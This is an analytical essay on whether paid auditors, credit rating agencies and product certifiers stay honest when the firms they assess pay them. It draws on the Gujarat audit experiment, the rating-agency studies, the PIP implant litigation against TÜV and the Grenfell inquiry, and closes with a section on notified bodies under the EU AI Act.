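J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says in its summary of the Gujarat experiment, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, that it is reasonable to assume adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results in other industries. Duflo and colleagues warn in their article that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Their caution seems right, at least about the size of the effect. If a laboratory wrongly passes 3% of products, no reform can reduce its false passes by 23 percentage points.

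Even in Gujarat, the researchers doubted that the reform would achieve as much at larger plants, which are audited by engineering colleges and similar institutions, most of them non-profit. They had no data on the accuracy of these audits, but speculated that these auditors care more about their reputations and have less incentive to distort results to win business.

A good product laboratory is more like one of those colleges than like a small firm selling audits below cost. It has its own equipment and its fee covers the test, so it has less reason to invent a reading. It is more likely to show the unconscious bias described earlier, for instance when deciding whether to repeat a failed run. Gujarat provides little evidence on whether assignment would prevent this bias, because the auditors there seem to have been making numbers up, which is easier to stop.

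The warning about price is easier to apply elsewhere, because a regulator can find out without an experiment whether laboratories are charging less than their tests cost. If they are, the regulator should suspect that they are skipping some of the tests.

Back-checks should work better for repeatable tests than they did in Gujarat. A plant's wastewater changes from day to day, so two honest teams can get different readings ten days apart. If honest readings often differ by 20%, an auditor who under-reports pollution by 10% will be hard to catch with a single back-check. If a second laboratory can normally reproduce a smoke-alarm result to within 2%, a 10% discrepancy would stand out. The two laboratories would need alarms from the same batch, and the manufacturer shouldn't choose the alarms.

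The second laboratory has to be independent too. Gujarat's back-checkers never competed for the audits they checked, because they held a different kind of certification. Duflo and colleagues still worry that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

Yearly random assignment may work less well for complicated products because each new tester has to learn the product, as with rotation. Pollution auditors needed only a few days at each plant. Where learning takes much longer, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

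Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Likewise, an honest laboratory will do little to make homes safer if an alarm maker can keep selling alarms that fail its tests.

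## Does reputation keep paid assessors honest? The record of credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which long dominated the industry with Moody's, uses a scale of steps, called notches, from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and the rest are high-yield. Defaults are public, so anyone can eventually compare an agency's grades with what happened to the borrowers. Few buyers of smoke alarms can check a testing laboratory's work this way. If concern for reputation keeps any vendor-paid assessor honest, it should keep rating agencies honest.

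Investors originally paid for ratings. John Moody sold the first ones in a printed volume in 1909, when no regulation referred to ratings. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that these ratings still changed bond yields, so investors must have thought them informative. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, partly because investors could use ratings without paying for them.

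### When inflated ratings earn more than honest ones

An issuer buys a rating because investors trust it. If investors catch an agency inflating one client's rating, its ratings lose value for its other clients too. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the strongest version of this argument, which is that an agency depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it.

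In *Rating the Raters* (2009), Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet modeled whether reputation keeps rating agencies honest. In their model, investors don't know whether an agency always tells the truth or lies when lying is profitable, and they learn from defaults. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex securities. When complex securities become its main business, it is too lenient at least some of the time. Once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating it can, because another honest rating would hardly improve that reputation.

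A simplified example with invented figures shows why an agency's mix of business matters. An agency earns $100 million a year from rating ordinary company bonds. It can also earn $1 million for each mortgage security it passes, but only 40% of them deserve to pass. If it passes them all, investors have a 10% chance each year of finding out, and discovery would cost the agency five years of honest income.

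| | 100 mortgage securities a year | 500 mortgage securities a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage fees if honest | $40 million | $200 million |
| Mortgage fees if it passes everything | $100 million | $500 million |
| Gain from leniency | $60 million | $300 million |
| Loss if investors find out | $700 million | $1,500 million |
| Expected loss | $70 million | $150 million |

In the smaller market, honesty is slightly more profitable than leniency. In the larger one, leniency earns twice what it costs, even though the agency has more to lose. Leniency becomes the more profitable choice above 125 securities a year. The laboratory in the earlier example had reason to stay honest because it would have risked 199 clients to please one, whereas a rating agency in a boom can please a whole class of clients at once.

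An agency may also lose less from being exposed than it seems. A crash tends to expose all the big agencies together, so issuers have no obviously better agency to hire. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, report that S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle a US government lawsuit over its ratings before the 2008 crisis. Yet in 2014 Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings. Mandel points out that the cases against S&P and Moody's both ended without a finding of fraud, which may have helped the agencies keep their clients. Many investors also need rated bonds to satisfy regulators, whatever they think of the agencies.

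### When issuers publish the best of several opinions

Even if every agency is honest, published ratings can be too high when an issuer can see several ratings and publish only the most favourable. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this with a model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009).

Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a security correctly, one notch too low or one notch too high. A single rating is then right on average. If the issuer collects two ratings and publishes the higher one, the published rating is on average 0.44 notches too high. With three, it is 0.67 notches too high. If the security is harder to judge and errors are two notches instead of one, the bias doubles.

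Reputation does not prevent this bias because no agency has done anything wrong. Investors could correct for it if they knew how many opinions the issuer had collected, but in the model they take published ratings at face value. Adding agencies increases the bias because the issuer has more opinions to choose from.

One remedy is to make issuers publish every opinion they obtain, which would remove this bias without changing who pays. In the model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, issuer-pays is efficient when disclosure is compulsory and less informative when it is not. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider letting investors commission the ratings. This reduces the bias, but the ratings might disappear because too few investors would pay for them.

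### S&P's switch in 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this overlap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P started charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

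The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings went up only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees.

Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out, as an explanation, changes in the economy that affected both agencies. But it can't show which agency was right before 1974. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid and become more accurate afterwards.

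Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues for this more favourable reading because a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to private information. He compared agencies that had switched to issuer-pay with ones that investors still paid, and found that the switch made ratings relatively more accurate and timely as predictors of default. In his view, the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found were better informed.

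Default is the right test of a rating, so Bonsall's result deserves a lot of weight. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and S&P's ratings rose on average. That could still happen if S&P had previously given companies lower ratings because it knew little about them. It is harder to see why this would have applied mainly to bonds that earned S&P higher fees, unless S&P also did more research on them. S&P may have both learned more about its clients and become keener to please them.

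### Fitch as a third competitor

Fitch's growth gave issuers another large agency to choose from. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effect using differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time. Where Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

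Those last two changes matter more than the higher ratings. If companies had simply become safer, ratings would have risen without becoming worse at predicting default. The study of garages that test vehicle emissions found a similar pattern.

But Fitch didn't enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where the other agencies' ratings were already getting worse for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no clear link between Fitch's share and the quality of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. It is therefore uncertain whether competition did harm. Neither paper offers much evidence that a third agency would make the first two more careful.

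### Advice and ratings in India

In 2010 India's securities regulator told rating agencies to disclose which issuers also bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker used the disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 had bought such services. Bo Becker also co-wrote the Fitch study.

Companies that buy advice tend to be larger and more profitable, so they would probably get better ratings anyway. Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't, and the more the company paid, the higher the rating.

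The gap was about one notch among companies whose agencies disagreed, with at least one rating just below an important cut-off. Indian mutual funds, for example, can only buy bonds rated BBB- or better. Baghai and Becker warn that this larger figure is less reliable because they selected the group partly by its ratings.

Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had a default rate about one percentage point higher than others with the same rating, compared with an average default rate of 3.8% in the sample. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies discovered strengths in the companies they advised that other agencies had missed. If they had, those companies should have defaulted less often than others with the same rating. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings within a company because it compares different companies.

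The agencies may have sold favourable ratings, or companies may have used the advice to learn how to game the agencies' models. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The agencies provided the other services through separate subsidiaries, but this safeguard evidently didn't prevent the problem.

The study shows what happens when one client becomes more valuable to an agency (a higher *V* in the earlier inequality). It doesn't compare issuer-pays with another system, because all the agencies in it relied on issuers for their rating fees. Its findings therefore support a ban on selling advice to rated clients more directly than they support taking away those clients' choice of agency.

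The researchers received support from three sources, none of them a rating agency: the Swedish House of Finance, Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, and a joint initiative of New York University and India's National Stock Exchange.

Some investors seem to notice inflated ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded a higher yield when an issuer-paid rating was more favourable than an investor-paid one. James discloses that S&P had hired him as an expert in litigation, but the finding isn't favourable to S&P. It supports Mandel's view that the market partly corrects the bias, though investors could correct for it here only because they also had the investor-paid rating.

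### When investors pay

Investor-paid agencies have conflicts too. When investors are about to buy a bond, a cautious rating helps them because it lowers the price. Mandel notes that once they own it, they would rather the agency was slow to downgrade it, since a downgrade makes their portfolios look worse to their customers and regulators.

Regulation can give investors a stronger reason to want high ratings. American insurers must hold capital against possible losses on their bonds, and lower-rated bonds require more. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied a period when the capital requirement was 1.3% for bonds in the lower part of investment grade and 4.6% for those just below investment grade.

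Suppose an insurer at that time owned $100 million of a bond that Moody's rated just inside investment grade and S&P just outside. When a bond had two ratings, the lower one counted, so the insurer needed $4.6 million of capital. When a bond had three, the second-lowest counted, so an investment-grade rating from a third agency would have reduced the requirement to $1.3 million. The insurer would have been glad to have that rating even if it agreed with S&P that the bond was below investment grade.

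Fazeli looked for signs of this at Egan-Jones, an American agency that investors paid. He studied 768 newly issued bonds from 2013 to 2015 and divided those that regulators treated as equally risky into four groups by yield. A higher yield usually means investors see more risk. Yet after he controlled for bond and issuer characteristics, bonds in the highest-yield group had about 2.8 times the odds of a better Egan-Jones rating as those in the lowest-yield group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just above 1 to about 8. Moody's ratings didn't show the same pattern.

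These results fit the theory that Egan-Jones was helping insurers hold high-yielding bonds cheaply, but Egan-Jones may have just disagreed with the market about those bonds. Fazeli's main tests compare ratings with yields. Comparing ratings with later defaults would have been more convincing.

Egan-Jones also had clients who had already bet on or against particular companies. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned the firm for false statements in its application to register as a rating agency. The firm had said it didn't know whether subscribers held long positions, which gain when a security rises in price, or short positions, which gain when it falls. But staff knew some clients' positions, and in at least three cases that information reached Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst.

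Tang, Peytcheva and Li, in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, tested whether knowing a client's investment position could bias a rating. They gave graduate business students the output of a rating model and told them that an important client held a long or a short position in the company. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower when it was short. The bias was smaller when they learned that the company's other investors were sophisticated. Professional analysts may behave differently, but the result resembles the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues found in students playing auditors.

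Investor-paid agencies also have less access to information. Before a bond goes on sale, the issuer usually works with the agency it has hired, while an outside agency has to rely on public documents. In Fazeli's sample, Moody's supplied 89% of the 843 ratings assigned at the time of issue, and Egan-Jones supplied almost none.

Studies disagree on whether issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings are more accurate. Bonsall's results favour issuer-paid agencies, while Baghai and Becker cite two studies that found investor-paid ratings more precise. Which kind is more accurate probably depends on how much an agency can learn from public information, and on whether its investors want accurate ratings or ratings that lower their capital charges.

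### Poor ratings when no new fees were at stake

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that changing the payer would disappoint reformers for a different reason. He looked at how S&P rated existing subprime bonds (backed by mortgages to borrowers with poor credit) after the market for new ones collapsed. Issuance fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and then to almost nothing, so S&P had no new subprime fees to win by keeping old ratings high.

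In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a market index would lose at least some of their principal (the money lent). S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. By July, the analysts expected 257 bonds to lose all their principal, and S&P rated 39 of those investment grade. All 257 later lost their full principal.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. In his view, the issuer-pays model and regulators' reliance on ratings had let the agency make money for decades without being good at judging credit. Removing its reason to be lenient wouldn't give its analysts that skill. He proposes making agencies earn some of their income by selling research to investors, who would stop buying it if it was poor.

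The ratings were plainly bad, but the period isn't a clean test of what happens without a conflict of interest, because S&P was still selling other ratings to many of the same banks. Downgrading quickly would also have meant admitting its earlier mistakes when lawsuits were likely, so concern for its reputation could have slowed it down. Lucas's comparison also relies on UBS research he helped write, though market prices implied an equally bleak outlook.

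Even so, he makes a good point about incentives. Lowering *q* in the earlier inequality removes a reason to distort the result, but it doesn't help a tester who can't tell a good product from a bad one.

### The board that Congress almost created

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign rating agencies to structured securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans. The SEC would have set up the board, and investors' representatives would have held most of its seats. An issuer would have had to get its first rating from the agency the board chose, but could then have bought more ratings from agencies it preferred.

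The Senate adopted the proposal by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. Negotiators from the two houses of Congress then weakened it. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first and allowed it to choose an alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but it never created the board. In 2014 it instead adopted rules that, among other things, barred an agency's sales staff from taking part in its ratings. SEC advisory committees discussed other ways of paying for ratings again in 2019 and 2020, but the issuer-pays model remained in place.

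Mandel sees two problems with assigned ratings beyond the weaker incentive to do good work. First, somebody has to decide which agencies are good enough to be assigned work. Default rates are the obvious measure, but judging them fairly takes a whole credit cycle of boom and downturn. Choosing agencies by their staff numbers and published methods would be quicker, but could admit mediocre ones. Second, agencies also rate government debt, so they might hesitate to downgrade a government that controlled their access to other work.

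Franken's plan partly answered the first objection, because the board would have reviewed the agencies' performance every year. But an agency could have looked excellent in every review from 2003 to 2006, when rising house prices kept defaults low. The second objection is harder to answer, although a board run mainly by investors would have been better protected than a government department.

Letting issuers buy further ratings may have been the plan's most useful feature, because each assigned rating would have been a back-check on the ones the issuer had chosen. If one agency kept giving higher grades than the assigned agencies, investors would have been warned well before any defaults. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that assignment works well alongside back-checks, though pollution auditors could take a new reading within days, while a bond may take years to default.

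### Private credit ratings

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds and insurers make to companies without a bank or a public bond sale. Many of these loans have a private rating, which a rating agency shares only with the borrower and its lenders. American insurers can use private ratings to work out how much capital they must hold.

This removes much of the public scrutiny that Mandel considers the main strength of issuer-pays. Journalists and rival analysts can't criticise a rating they never see, and outsiders may not hear about a default either. The lender is no longer a reliable check, because an insurer that wants a lower capital charge shares the borrower's interest in a high rating.

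In October 2025 a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that life insurers' growing use of smaller agencies for private ratings could inflate assessments of credit quality. The following month Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, compared the practice with the shopping for ratings that preceded the 2008 crisis. UBS competes with private lenders, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

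Analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American insurance regulation, found that private ratings averaged more than two notches higher than their own assessments of the same securities. Both grades are opinions, so the gap doesn't prove that the agencies were wrong. Only defaults will show which grades were more accurate.

The NAIC kept the existing payment system and added a check. Under rules that took effect at the start of 2026, its analysts can challenge a rating at least three notches from their own assessment. If the challenge succeeds, the insurer can no longer use that rating to set its capital. An agency that regularly lost such challenges would become less useful to insurers even if the public never saw its ratings. But a rating inflated by two notches could not be challenged under this rule, and could still lower the capital an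 insurer needs.

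## Do accreditation and liability keep paid testers honest? Medical devices and building products

Concern for their reputations has not reliably kept rating agencies honest, but paid testers can also be constrained by the need for government approval and the threat of lawsuits from victims. Notified bodies, which certify medical devices in the European Union, face both constraints. Many are private companies that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale.

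### How a manufacturer hires a notified body

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, the manufacturer was responsible for making sure its products met the rules. For riskier devices, it also had to engage a notified body, according to *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. The notified body audited the manufacturer's quality-control system for design, production and final inspection, and for some devices it also reviewed a design dossier. Once the notified body had approved these, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the European Economic Area.

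The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body, which could be in another country. The state that designated the body was responsible for supervising it, checking its competence and impartiality much as an accreditation body would. A German authority could therefore be supervising the certifier of a French factory whose products went to patients in Spain.

A notified body's auditors mainly checked whether the factory was following its approved system, by sampling documents and interviewing staff. They were not required to test the devices on every visit.

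### Industrial gel in breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. Its notified body was part of the German group TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed that approval three times. In March 2004 it also approved PIP's silicone implant design, which specified a medical gel from the American company NuSil.

By then PIP had been using another gel for well over a year. The criminal investigation found that PIP began filling implants with a cheap industrial silicone in October 2002. PIP deleted its purchases of this gel from its computer records, and its employees hid the gel before TÜV's audit visits, which were always announced.

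But PIP didn't alter its records of NuSil purchases. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel at all in 2004. It made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors visited in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department but didn't notice the discrepancy.

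The French health products agency discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. TÜV suspended its certificates later that month, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that PIP had sold nearly a million of the defective implants and that there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. Of about 30,000 women with the implants in France, 7,500 had suffered a rupture, leak, inflammation or other adverse event.

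PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. PIP had no money left to compensate anyone, so many of the women sued TÜV.

### The rulings on TÜV's liability

Judges disagreed for ten years about whether TÜV had done anything wrong. The table lists the main rulings.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Frankenthal, Germany | Not liable |
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
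| January 2014 | Zweibrücken, Germany (appeal) | Not liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence (appeal) | Not liable, overturning the 2013 Toulon ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon, in a case with new claimants | Liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Sets out the notified body's duties and leaves liability to national law |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashes the 2015 ruling and orders a retrial in Paris |
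| January 2021 | Versailles (appeal) | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence (appeal) | Liable, upholding the 2017 Toulon ruling |
| May 2021 | Paris (appeal) | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liable, but quashes the Versailles ruling and both of the other courts' start dates |

In its first judgment, the Toulon court took a broad view of the certifier's job. CMS says the court thought notified bodies had a public role and TÜV's task had been easy because only one gel was authorised. A surprise visit would have uncovered the unauthorised gel, and comparing the amount of NuSil gel with the number of implants would have revealed the shortfall. TÜV had to pay a total of €5.8 million to about 1,700 women while experts assessed their injuries. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had met its obligations, and the women were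 told to pay the money back, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

German judges took a narrower view of TÜV's duties. A patient named Schmitt sought €40,000 from TÜV for pain and suffering, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The appeal court in Zweibrücken had considered announced inspections sufficient, according to the Bundesgerichtshof (2018), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required.

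As CMS summarises the EU court's ruling, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law would decide when patients could claim damages. The Bundesgerichtshof then dismissed Schmitt's appeal. In another case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients couldn't claim under the contract between PIP and its notified body, which left only claims on other legal grounds.

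In France, the dispute was now about what should have made TÜV suspicious. When the Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in 2018, it said TÜV had an "obligation of vigilance". TÜV replied that the fraud was undetectable, according to *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

In January 2021 the Versailles court accepted TÜV's position. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) quotes the court as finding that TÜV had reacted appropriately to the information it received and could not be blamed for making no unannounced visits. Four weeks later the court in Aix, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, reached the opposite conclusion in a different case. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that known safety concerns about breast implants increased the certifier's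 duty of vigilance. The court therefore found that TÜV should have checked where the raw materials came from, and that the mismatch between gel and implants should have led to unannounced visits. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents didn't prove that they had the certified model.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a limited period. It thought there were enough warning signs by September 2006. Auditors had repeatedly found problems with sterilisation and with PIP's handling of complaints and incidents, and had been unable to check a complaints database created that February.

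TÜV had a reasonable argument against the gel comparison. PIP bought eight different silicone gels from NuSil and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV said auditors normally checked samples of documents and would make this comparison only if they already suspected the gel. It also cited French health authorities' figures in which the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants from 2002 to 2007 was similar to other manufacturers'.

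Old stock might explain a few months without purchases, but it seems unlikely to explain a whole year in which production rose sharply. TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It added that TÜV could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

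The Cour de cassation was stricter about dates. It quashed the Paris court's start date of September 2006 because the missing purchases were already a warning sign before then, and the Aix ruling's start date of April 2001 because the fraud only began in late 2002. It left the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon. In two further rulings in 2024, it confirmed that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

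In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, most of them British, final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that the women's lawyer expected more such decisions over the next two years.

### Was payment the problem?

The best evidence that TÜV's commercial interests mattered concerns its French subsidiary. TÜV Rheinland France wasn't a notified body, but its employees carried out or joined all the audits and signed nearly every final report. In a second judgment of May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld findings that these employees had played down the problems they saw and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. It also managed PIP's commercial relationship with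 the German notified body, including setting that body's fee.

TÜV disputed that any of this showed a lack of independence. It said the Paris court had relied mostly on events after 2006, and on facts such as two auditors also handling the certification's finances. In these rulings, the courts did not find that TÜV overlooked the fraud to keep a client. The criminal courts treated TÜV as one of PIP's victims, though that doesn't rule out carelessness in detecting the fraud.

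An assigned auditor paid from a pooled fund could have made the same mistakes if it had announced its visits and not checked the quantities of gel. France's health agency didn't depend on PIP for fees, but it took more than seven years to discover the fraud. The PIP case is therefore much better evidence for surprise visits and checks on raw materials than for changing who pays.

The case also shows a weakness in the EU court's rule. If a certifier has to look harder only when it has evidence of a problem, a certifier that looks less hard will have fewer duties. The French courts reduced this problem by treating the purchase records as evidence, even though the auditors had failed to notice what the records meant.

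Liability increases *L*, the tester's loss from exposure in the earlier inequality. The second Toulon judgment alone ordered €60 million in provisional payments to 20,000 women. If each eventually received between €6,000 and €47,000, TÜV would owe between €120 million and €940 million.

Such a bill should deter any certifier, but it may take many years to arrive. The Cour de cassation settled the principle more than eighteen years after the November 2004 audit. At 5% interest, €100 million payable in eighteen years is worth about €42 million today. In 2004 a certifier also had little reason to expect that courts would hold it liable. The deterrent should be stronger now, at least in France, but CMS expected notified bodies to review their insurance and pass the cost on to manufacturers. Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it weakens the deterrent unless careless certifiers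 pay higher premiums.

### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested how notified bodies treated a potential client. They invented a metal hip implant based on a product that its manufacturer had recalled for safety reasons. They wrote in its dossier that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. They then took the dossier to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotes.

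Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a BMJ press release, reports that the fake hip's design was passed as acceptable. Some notified bodies were willing to skip crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at a Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, though the body later said it was fully complying with the law. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

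The notified bodies competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, with further charges for annual checks. The quotes may have varied partly because they covered different work, but €2,750 is unlikely to pay for a careful review of a high-risk implant. Gujarat's pollution auditors had also charged less than an honest audit cost.

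Rules against consulting didn't always work either. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and give advice during the assessment. In South Korea, the reporters found three legally separate companies under one umbrella organisation. One did notified-body work and the other two advised manufacturers.

The reporters didn't survey a representative sample of notified bodies, and they mostly heard sales talk. A notified body that sounded accommodating might have become stricter once it saw more evidence. Even so, the investigation is better evidence than the PIP case of what happens when manufacturers choose their certifier, because the reporters didn't hide the implant's dangers. A manufacturer with a dangerous hip implant could evidently have found a certifier willing to take it on.

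### Surprise visits, stricter approval and longer queues

The European Commission introduced interim measures in September 2013, partly in response to PIP. CMS says they included unannounced inspections, checks on product samples, rules on conflicts of interest and limits on subcontracting. National authorities would also assess notified bodies jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states, which makes it harder for a country to be lenient with its own certifiers.

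The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in May 2021, made these checks stricter and required every notified body to reapply for designation. A notified body now has to audit a manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a factory bought matches the number of devices it made, which could have caught PIP in 2004.

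The regulation also makes it harder for manufacturers to shop for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

The number of notified bodies fell sharply from more than 70 in 2012 when they all had to reapply, and had recovered to about 50 by 2025. The new rules also gave each of them more work. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the regulation and received only 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures. Many waited between 13 and 18 months. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates, because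 hospitals might otherwise have lost access to products that patients needed.

Long queues help independence because a notified body with more applicants than it can handle loses little by turning one away. The expected cost of honesty, *q* times *V*, is therefore low. But delays keep better devices from patients, and a manufacturer that has waited a year for one body may be unable to switch even if that body does poor work.

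In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision to reduce these costs. It would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and lower fees for the smallest manufacturers. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. Dropping the five-year renewal could help independence slightly, because it removes a regular occasion on which the notified body might lose the client, but it also removes a regular thorough check.

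### Cladding and insulation at Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had misled the market about the fire safety of their cladding and insulation, and that the bodies testing and certifying the products had made this easier.

Grenfell Tower's cladding panels had a flammable plastic core. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that the panels performed much worse in a fire when folded into cassettes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It didn't give those results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier paid by manufacturers. The BBA's certificate was misleading about how both forms would behave in a fire. The BBA should have learned of the problem through its contract with Arconic, but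 it didn't insist that Arconic comply with the contract.

Most of the insulation came from Celotex. Celotex put fire-resistant boards in critical places on the wall used in a large 2014 fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. The test report didn't mention the boards, so readers couldn't tell that the wall that passed differed from the one Celotex described in its marketing.

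The inquiry addressed payment more explicitly than the French courts had in the PIP case. It concluded that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous enough for the people who relied on its certificates. It also blamed incompetence at the BBA and a lack of scientific rigour at BRE. Changing who paid would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

Accreditation didn't solve the problem. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assessed the certifiers, relied too heavily on trust and on the certifiers' willingness to be open with it. An accreditation body that mainly reviews procedures can miss an incorrect certificate, just as an auditor who does the same can miss a manufacturer's use of the wrong gel.

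The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator take over product certification, that certificates include all the test results supporting them, and that manufacturers give the regulator each product's full testing history. The last requirement would prevent a manufacturer from showing only its best result, the same problem addressed by making bond issuers disclose every rating they obtain.

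In its February 2025 response, the government agreed to create a single regulator but said that it shouldn't test or certify products, because this would give it a new conflict of interest. That is a fair concern, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have to admit its own mistake to act against it. The government instead proposed tighter oversight of private testing and certification bodies. It published plans for the single regulator in December 2025, and in January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator into a new body intended as a first step towards the single regulator. If manufacturers continue to choose their certifiers, the success of this approach will depend on whether the new overseer trusts those certifiers less than the old one did.

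### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, although the developers of most such systems can assess their own. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consulting work that would compromise its independence. When a notified body is required, the developer can usually choose any that is designated for the job, but a public authority assesses certain biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities. Under the Act, smaller companies should pay proportionately lower fees. Like the medical device rules, this is a regulated form of vendor-pays, because the Act doesn't set up a pooled fund or assign notified bodies to developers.

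## Who pays for evaluations of frontier AI systems

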